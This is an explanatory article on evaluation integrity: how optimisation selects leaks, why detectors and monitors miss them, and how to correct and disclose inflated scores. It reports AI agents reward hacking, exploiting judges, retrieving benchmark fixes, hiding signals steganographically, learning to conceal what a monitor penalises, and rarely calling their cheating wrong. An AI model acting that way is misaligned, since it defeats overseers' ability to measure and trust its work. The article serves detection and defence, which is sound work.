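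The example assumes that leaks always outscore honest candidates, which is true of a full answer key but not of a weak leak. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 9,900 honest candidates is about 3.8 standard deviations above the honest average, while the best of five missed leaks is only about 1.2 above the average for leaks. A leak would therefore have to add about 2.7 standard deviations to a candidate's score for the best missed leak to match the best honest candidate.

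### When misses are correlated

The 99.4% also depends on the detector missing each leak independently. If all 100 leaks use the same trick, and the detector has a 5% chance of not recognising that trick, the chance that a leak wins is only 5%. If the leaks use 20 different tricks, the chance is 64%.

Correlated misses are harder to correct because running the same detector again repeats them. Adding a second detector that also catches 95% of leaks, with independent errors, would lower the chance that a leak gets through in the original example from 99.4% to 22%, but adding one that misses the same leaks would not lower it at all.

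Such blind spots also distort estimates of how much a detector misses. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used one panel of language models to confirm cheating and another to see whether a reviewer would notice it. They point out that cheats both panels missed were not counted, so the measured miss rate may be too low.

### Which leaks a search finds first

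A search can select a leak only if it finds it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. The judges sometimes accepted worthless answers of 14 known kinds. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. If 2% of answers are of one kind and the judge accepts 60% of those, about three of the 256 answers in each training step earn an undeserved reward.

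The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of exploit it used had the highest product, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A list of a judge's weaknesses is therefore not enough to predict which one a search will find.

The most common exploit can also change as training continues. In six runs, a different kind of worthless answer spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the earlier kind. Once most answers use an exploit that sometimes fails, another that fails less often has an advantage. These experiments used a single small model, and the researchers had to add the worthless answers to its earlier training because it almost never produced them by itself.

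A longer search can also replace a legitimate solution it has already found. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which a language model wrote programs that decide which parts of another model's working memory to discard. At iteration 1,073, the best program was legitimate and scored 90.7. By iteration 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 had replaced it. The new program discarded nothing, so its score matched the result with no discarding.

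The same fault had produced scores of 95.6 in two earlier runs. The programs from those runs scored 68.2 and 27.0 after the researchers repaired them and tested them with slightly more discarding. Shorter searches can have the same problem. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search of only fifty iterations for better rules for managing a computer's cache, and attributes part of the resulting 3% to 5.1% improvement to gaps in the evaluation software.

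### How CycleGAN hid photographs in maps

Training can also produce a hidden encoding that nobody designed. CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs, without needing matching pairs. It does this with two main losses, which are measures of error that training tries to reduce:

- The *adversarial loss* measures realism. A further network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish generated maps from real ones, and training makes the generated maps harder to distinguish. Another discriminator does the same for photographs.
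- The *cycle-consistency loss* measures reconstruction. If F turns a photograph x into a map and G turns the map back into a photograph, this loss includes the difference between G(F(x)) and x. It includes the same comparison for maps.

The original photograph is the evaluation target for the reconstruction, and G can receive information about it only through the generated map. Real maps leave out most of what a photograph shows. Photographs with different roof colours or tree positions can correspond to the same map, so no network could reliably restore those details from a map with no hidden information.

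The two losses together reward hiding the details in the map, because the reconstruction would be poor without them, but the output wouldn't look like a map if they were openly displayed. A faint pattern improves the reconstruction while still looking realistic to the discriminator. Because both networks train together, G can become more sensitive to the pattern as F produces it.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler discovered this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) after training the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They gave it a photograph that was not in the training data and showed a white roof with black dots. The generated map showed that area as plain grey, yet the reconstructed photograph had every dot in the right place.

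An image has plenty of room for such a signal. A map of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 196,608 numbers. If each number stored one bit by being slightly higher or lower, the map could hold about 25 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed photograph.

People looking at the maps would miss the signal because it changed the colours only slightly and varied from pixel to pixel. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast, a texture appeared in parts of the generated map that had looked empty. They then tested whether the reconstruction depended on it:

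| Change to the generated map | Effect on the reconstructed photograph |
|---|---|
| Fine random noise of about 3 levels in 256 | Nearly as large as from much stronger noise |
| Smoother noise, spread over neighbouring pixels | Small |
| JPEG compression | Destroyed the reconstruction |

The fine noise was too faint to see and left the roads and buildings on the map unchanged, so G's output should have changed very little if G had relied on those visible shapes. The reasoning is the same as in other intervention tests, but here the researchers changed the suspected carrier of the leak instead of the target. The smoother noise served as a control and showed that G was not equally sensitive to every small change.

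When Chu and colleagues added a tree to a grass field in a photograph, the generated map also changed far from the tree, where a reviewer would not think to look. They could also make G produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint signal to an unrelated map. The signal needed became weaker as training went on, which supports the view that the two networks had adapted to each other.

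### Later remedies for CycleGAN

Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed a denoising network between the two generators to remove the faint signal before reconstruction. According to *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), the denoiser did not change during training and affected only the cycle-consistency loss. Images from the modified system were better training data for a network that labels the parts of a scene. But Porav and colleagues claim only that the method reduces the hidden information. During training, any hidden signal that passes through the fixed denoiser would still improve the reconstruction.

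*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the information an open channel. The system separates features that have a counterpart in the other kind of image from those that don't, such as place names, which appear on maps but not in aerial photographs. It passes the unmatched features directly to the reconstruction network and adds noise to the generated image to destroy any hidden copy. A penalty limits how much can go through the open channel. Without the penalty, the network could send everything that way, and image quality became much worse.

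StegoGAN is designed to stop image translation from adding false features. When translating scans of healthy brains, CycleGAN wrongly produced tumour-like areas in 21.9 of every 10,000 pixels, compared with 1.1 for StegoGAN. StegoGAN needs tuning, partly because deciding which features count as unmatched takes judgment.

The *StegoGAN* paper also lists blurring, compression and added noise as remedies. The most direct remedy it lists is to stop scoring how well the network reconstructs photographs from maps. Training then no longer rewards the network for putting the photograph's details in the map.

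### Final checks, filters and penalties

A detector can check the finished solution, filter candidates during the search, or supply a penalty in training. Each use puts more selection pressure on the detector than the one before.

A detector used only as a final check does not influence the search. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* compares this with using the detector as a penalty. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce a good model, and 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones pass a test. Out of 100 ideas, nine good models and nine bad ones pass. If the developer tries ideas at random until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer trains every model to pass, and the test is easy to get around, the chance probably stays close to 10%.

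Readers objected that training ideas may tend to succeed or fail together, and the post concedes that the advantage is small if good models are rare. If 1% of models are good and they pass twice as often as bad ones, the chance that a model is good rises to only about 2% once it passes. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back for testing.

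The benefit of a final check also depends on what the developer does when the winner fails it. In the example with 10,000 candidates, the developer could reject a flagged winner and continue down the ranking until a candidate passes. This selects the highest-scoring unflagged candidate, which is a leak 99.4% of the time, the same result as filtering the whole search with the detector. If the developer instead stops at the first flag and looks for the route by which the target leaked, the chance of accepting a leak is 5%.

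When the detector filters candidates during the search, it also affects which ones have descendants. Suppose it never recognises one kind of leak, which accounts for five of the 100 leaks. The search keeps the best 100 unflagged candidates and makes 100 variants of each, all of which inherit any leak. The five missed leaks then have 500 descendants, or 5% of the next generation. Because leaking candidates score higher, these descendants fill all 100 places in the next selection, and every candidate in the third generation leaks. The unchanged detector, which caught 95% of leaks at the start, now catches none.

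If the detector missed leaks at random, they would still take over, but one generation later. Flags would rise from 95 to 9,500 per generation, which anyone watching would notice. When the detector consistently misses the same kind of leak, it doesn't flag the candidates that inherit it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment that went wrong in this way. The researcher Ofria tried to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, he measured the organism's replication speed in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it was faster than its parent.

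Replication speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria changed the inputs to match the normal environment, but speeds kept rising. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so they could pass the test by chance and replicate faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

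*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to that collection, presents 26 cases of unexpected solutions from modern AI. The researchers chose memorable examples for both collections, so neither can show how often such problems occur.

A training penalty adds more pressure because training can reinforce any change that makes a flag slightly less likely, even before a candidate evades the detector. CycleGAN's discriminator acted similarly, penalising maps that looked unrealistic but leaving the faint signal in place. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal what the monitor penalises, though careful design can reduce this.

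They also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts how well it will hold up. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors did at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate but made systematic errors. In *hacktrace* (2026), one detector still recognised shortcuts after being used as a penalty in training, while a simpler one stopped working. Detectors can weaken even when they aren't used in training, as the signs of contamination did when reasoning models went through ordinary reinforcement learning.

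### Running a search with these limits in mind

At least one detector should work differently from the scorer and stay out of the search until the end. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report that AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, sometimes exploited weak checks. For example, a scorer might test a function only at certain points when the problem requires it to be positive everywhere, so a function that dips below zero between those points would pass. In one case the researchers had a construction from the search formally proved, which rules out errors of this kind. For research agents, Huang and colleagues recommend recomputing results independently and using metrics that the agent can't control.

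An outside detector loses value each time its verdict leads to another search. If every new search produces a leaking winner and the detector misses 5% of leaks at random, there is a better than even chance that at least one of the first 14 winners will pass.

Reviewers should examine the highest-scoring candidates more strictly than the rest. In the original example, five leaks remain among about 9,905 unflagged candidates. If a reviewer has time to check only 20, a random sample has about a 1% chance of including a leak, but the 20 highest-scoring candidates include all five.

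The search should log every candidate, including those it rejects, with its score and any flags. Poudel and colleagues could go back to the honest program from iteration 1,073 because they still had a record of it. *EPOCH* (2026) keeps rejected paths on record and also sets rules for the evidence a candidate needs before a search may keep it as a discovery. Researchers can also use the log to see whether flags are becoming more or less common over time.

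Blocking a leak is better than penalising it, because a penalty works only when the detector detects the leak. Poudel and colleagues made their evaluator reject, without a score, any program that kept the wrong amount of memory. Other leaks can remain after one is blocked, and the agents in Anthropic's April study found new shortcuts after each patch.

The search should stop when its gains no longer appear on fresh data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes how, when a system generates N answers and returns the highest-scoring one, true quality often rises and then falls as N grows. Combining several scorers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the working score rises by two points while the score on fresh items stays flat, further search is probably only inflating the working score. The team should plan only a few checks on fresh data, because each one makes that data a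 little less fresh.

### When there is no leak to select

Selection can't favour a leak that no candidate contains. If the search has no access to the labels, the scorer or earlier solutions, and the scorer's feedback reveals little, a large number of candidates is not in itself a reason for alarm. Some scoring errors are also harmless. In Wahi's example, a scorer adds the same bonus to every candidate, so every score is wrong but the ranking is still correct.

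Lyu and colleagues' control runs support this. Before they added worthless answers to the training data, their model produced such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Three runs that started from a model that hadn't been trained on those answers showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. One judge almost never accepted such answers, and none of the six runs against it led to exploitation, even though the model had learned to produce them. Attempts to mislead the reviewer also failed in Anthropic's August study, where the agents couldn't read the held-out data.

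A larger search is more likely to produce a leak that the detector misses. If one candidate in a million contains a leak, a search of 10,000 candidates is unlikely to produce any, but a search of ten million would produce about ten. A detector that catches 95% of leaks would miss at least one of those ten about 40% of the time.

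## Judging a flagged solution and correcting its score

Any of these detectors can raise a false alarm, and the share of flags that are false depends on how common leaks are among the solutions checked. Anthropic's August study confirmed cheating in 2.4% of its methods. At that rate, 24 of every 1,000 solutions would involve cheating. A detector that caught 90% of such cases and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones would flag about 22 of the 24 and about 49 of the 976 clean solutions, so about 31% of its flags would be correct.

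If a share b of solutions cheat, and the detector has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, the share of flags that are right is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Measured values of b vary enormously. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched old logs of agent tests in 2025. They found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating, and treat these figures as lower bounds. *BAITBENCH* (2026) deliberately plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1% of its judges' verdicts were "reward hacking". The same detector would give these results:

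| Share of solutions that cheat | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (looking up newer code on SWE-bench Verified) | 2% |
| 0.3% (searching for answers on Cybench, a security benchmark) | 5% |
| 2.4% (Anthropic's August study) | 31% |
| 4.8% (crashing the server on CVE-Bench, another security benchmark) | 48% |
| 57.1% (planted shortcuts) | 96% |

The best estimate of b comes from the same model on the same benchmark. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* reports confirmed deliberate exploits on 73% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it compared for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, though the two models may have been run in different setups.

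### Adding a second check

A second detector with the same error rates and independent errors would confirm about 19 of the 22 correct flags and only about two of the 49 false ones. Requiring both detectors to flag a solution would therefore raise the share of correct flags from 31% to 89%, but it would lower the share of cheats caught from 90% to 81%.

Most of this benefit disappears if both checks make the same mistakes. Suppose both are language models that react to the phrase "ground truth" in a comment, and the second also flags 80% of the clean solutions that the first wrongly flagged. About 39 false flags then remain, and only 33% of the confirmed flags are correct.

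*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) counts a solution as a confirmed hack only if a scan finds one of three known exploits in the code and the solution passes the ordinary tests but fails a stricter version. The scan alone could flag exploit code that never ran or that a correct solution didn't need, and a solution could fail the stricter tests for an unrelated reason. The rule still misses any exploit that the scan doesn't look for.

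*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* uses a second judge to challenge the first. If the first judge calls a pass legitimate, the second tries to establish a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge calls the pass unearned, the second checks whether the evidence supports that verdict. Another model settles disagreements. This process changed 7.9% of cases.

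People disagree about these cases too. Two of the researchers labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on 34 about whether the pass was legitimate. They agreed on only 31 when they also had to say whether an unearned pass was a hack, and the same person was always harsher. The judges matched all 31 agreed labels, but those were probably the clearer cases, and even for such cases the judges' true error rate could be as high as 9%.

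### From suspicion to proof

Evidence against a solution comes in roughly this order of strength:

| Evidence | Another possible explanation | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| An implausible score | A real advance, or an easy test | A query to whoever ran the search, and a request for the logs |
| A statistical flag | A false alarm | A second check of a different kind, and a re-run |
| A located encoding | The solution contains the leak but doesn't use it | Holding back the result while someone removes the encoding and re-runs |
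| A lower score once the encoding is gone | The "leak" was a legitimate feature | A corrected score, if real use lacks the information |
| A failed intervention test | A fault in the altered test | Disqualifying the score |

Questions about a flagged solution should go to the people responsible, not the agent, because the models in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time.

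OpenAI began investigating SWE-bench Verified after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, quoted a comment from one of the original fixes word for word.

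That showed the encoding was in the models' weights. It didn't measure how many points the memorised fixes had added to any model's score, so it was a good reason to stop using the benchmark but not to lower any one model's score by a specific amount.

A lower score on new cases also has to be compared with the drop ordinary solutions show before it counts as proof. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 long engineering tasks. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, solutions scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases the agents could see. Some hidden cases differed by design, and solutions often fit the visible cases too closely without any cheating, so a flagged solution that loses 18 points on these tasks has dropped no more than an ordinary one.

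Removing a score doesn't require proof of intent. CAISI's *Background* says that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. Accusing someone of cheating requires more evidence. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* calls an unearned pass a violation only if there is evidence of a mechanism, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one case, an agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric called for an existing one. The solution shouldn't have passed, but nothing suggested that the agent had exploited the grader.

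### Three ways to correct a score

Three common ways to estimate what a solution would have scored without the leak are to remove the leak and retrain, to score only the items the leak didn't affect, and to score the solution on a fresh set of items. These methods can give quite different answers.

A hypothetical model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Of 1,000 test patients, 300 come from Hospital A, which fills in a "return ward" column for everyone who comes back. The other hospitals leave that column blank. The model is right for all of Hospital A's patients and 80% of the other 700, so it scores 86%.

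| Method | Hospital A (30% of patients) | Other hospitals (70%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Remove the column and retrain | 70% | 82% | 78.4% |
| Score only unaffected patients | – | 80% | 80% |
| Score the original model on fresh patients | 60% | 80% | 74% |

The figure for unaffected patients is the highest of the three corrected scores because it leaves out Hospital A, whose patients are harder to predict. Retraining includes them, but it produces a different model. Without the column, the new model learned more from the other features and improved slightly even on patients from the other hospitals.

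The fresh set consists of newly discharged patients, with each column as it stood on the day of discharge, so "return ward" is blank for everyone. The original model has learned that a blank from Hospital A means the patient won't return, so it predicts no return for all of them and is right for the 60% who don't.

Someone deciding whether to use the submitted model needs the 74% figure, which implies 12 points of score inflation. Someone comparing training methods would want the 78.4%, because it estimates what the method achieves with sound data. The 80% is not useful for either purpose unless the model will be used only at the other hospitals.

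The evaluator can check whether the fresh set is harder by scoring the retrained model on both sets. If that model scores about 78% on each, difficulty doesn't explain the original model's drop.

### Runs that used an exploit

An agent often gains access to the evaluation target in only some of its runs. An evaluator can count those runs as failures, discard them, or repeat them after blocking that access.

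Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro shows how much this choice matters. As Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports, the model scored 87.1%, and the auditor classed 63% of its successful fixes as retrieved. The first two rows below are calculations from those figures, and the last is Cursor's result after it removed the repository history and restricted internet access:

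| Treatment of retrieved fixes | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 32% |
| Discard them | 71% |
| Repeat the benchmark with the routes closed | 73.0% |

Counting retrieved fixes as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved any of those tasks itself. The repeat suggests it could have solved most of them. Discarding the retrieved fixes came close here, but it won't always, because agents may cheat mainly on particular tasks. When METR discarded the cheating runs in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate, which is why the 71-hour figure has such a wide interval.

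Repeating a run also changes some results by chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a parallel repair of the benchmark that blocked leaks. For one model, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If chance flips are about as common in each direction, the leaks account for roughly 171 of the 186 lost passes.

The evaluator also has to check that the route is closed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a repair that blocked the recorded exploit, a command that read a protected file from the repository's history. The command failed when repeated, but a readable copy of a hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. Testing a repair therefore requires both replaying the old exploit and running new attempts with agents that are free to look for another way in.

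### Hard cases

Some shortcuts also work in real use. A programmer fixing a bug can search the web and read a project's history, and Jain notes that broad access may be part of the task in some evaluations. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI had forbidden agents on CVE-Bench to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, but found this rule too strict. It now lets them download the target's source code, as human researchers would, but still forbids them to look up exploits. If performance with and without access both matter, the evaluator can report a score for each, since they measure different abilities.

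A strong feature is harder to judge when nobody knows when its value was recorded. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.91 with the feature and 0.84 without it, and the database keeps no old values. The cautious course is to report 0.84 as the main result and 0.91 as what the model might reach if the feature proves legitimate. To settle the question, the team can save the feature's value when it makes each new prediction and compare it with the database later, concluding that the feature leaks if many values changed after the outcome.

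Contamination or an open route may barely affect the score. In Cursor's stricter setup, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on each of two benchmarks, far less than Opus 4.8 Max did. The evaluator should disclose the open route for both models, but has little reason to discard Opus 4.6's score because of it. This comparison does not measure the effect of fixes memorised in training, because both setups leave the model's weights unchanged.

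If a model recognises a test but behaves the same as it otherwise would, its score needs no correction. However, an evaluator can only establish that the behaviour is the same to within a margin of error. If a model refuses 80% of 500 requests that look like tests and 80% of 500 matched requests that look real, the true difference could still be about five points either way. The evaluator should report that margin along with the evidence of recognition, because a later version might start to behave differently when it recognises a test.

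### What organisations did in 2025 and 2026

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, penalise a model's conduct differently from a submitter's. If a model exploits a loophole, such as finding a solution online, they score that trial zero. If the submitter alters the benchmark or supplies answers, they remove the whole entry. They removed OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, because its program contained encrypted solutions, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. They also removed QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, which had uploaded the test files for each task. QuantFlow called this an accident, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit. A third agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions in several trials, and the maintainers changed the scores for those trials to zero.

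Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every passing trial, and a language model reviews each record. Submitters can challenge its findings, which matters because many flags can be false when cheating is rare.

Cole and colleagues also score a trial zero for deliberate cheating, but only if the exploit reached the work they graded. This rule changed the scores of eight of the 2,912 trials and did not change any model's rank. PostTrainBench, in which agents train a language model, gives flagged runs the untrained model's score. The two rules are similar because a zero on OWE-Bench means no improvement on the starting solution.

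METR usually counts cheating runs as failures. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers check the flags before anyone changes a score. CAISI suggests that evaluators discard the affected runs by hand if cheating is rare, and build automatic failure into the scoring if it is common. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them.

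When Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro with the routes closed, the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in Jain's results on that benchmark. Jain gives this as one reason Cursor doesn't treat the standard score as reliable.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Besides the memorised fixes, it had found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, though OpenAI didn't audit the rest. It later had to withdraw its advice about the replacement benchmark.

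OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracted its recommendation. Hyrax (2026) dates this audit to July 8, 2026. Some tests reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the faults push scores in both directions, and OpenAI couldn't correct old scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

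Repaired benchmarks need the same scrutiny. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, released after a 404-hour repair, and found that wrong solutions could pass 23 of them. One such solution was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. These results don't show how often agents exploit the tests.

### What to disclose

CAISI learned from other people's transcripts how much an evaluation's setup matters. It had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify which to use. Public logs also let outsiders measure how much the git-history loophole had affected SWE-bench's leaderboard.

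Where transcripts have to stay private, a report can still include:

- how many candidates the search tried, counting rejected ones and those from agents that shared results, and how it chose the winner
- which routes the team closed, how it tested that they were closed, and which it left open
- which detectors it used, their known error rates, and whether they filtered candidates during the search or only checked the finished solution
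- how many flags the detectors raised, how many people confirmed, and the score under each reasonable treatment of those cases
- the result on a fresh set, with its size, its source and the number of times anyone had used it

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers two language models. Their developers removed leaked repository history from the affected benchmarks and ran all the reported tests on the repaired versions. They then checked for hacking with a judge and manual review, and found no significant amount.

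An agent's forecast of its own score can't replace the fresh-set result. Cole and colleagues asked agents to predict how their solutions would do on hidden cases, and the agents overestimated by 21 points on average.

The whole disclosure can fit in a paragraph, as in this invented example: "We scored 1,240 candidates on 2,000 held-out items and kept the best. The agents had no internet access or repository history, and 20 new runs revealed no other way to get the answers. After the search, a language model read every transcript and flagged 31 candidates. Two reviewers confirmed that four of these had cheated, and we excluded them. The winner scored 83.1% on the held-out items and 81.4% (± 1.1 points) on 5,000 fresh items that we used once."
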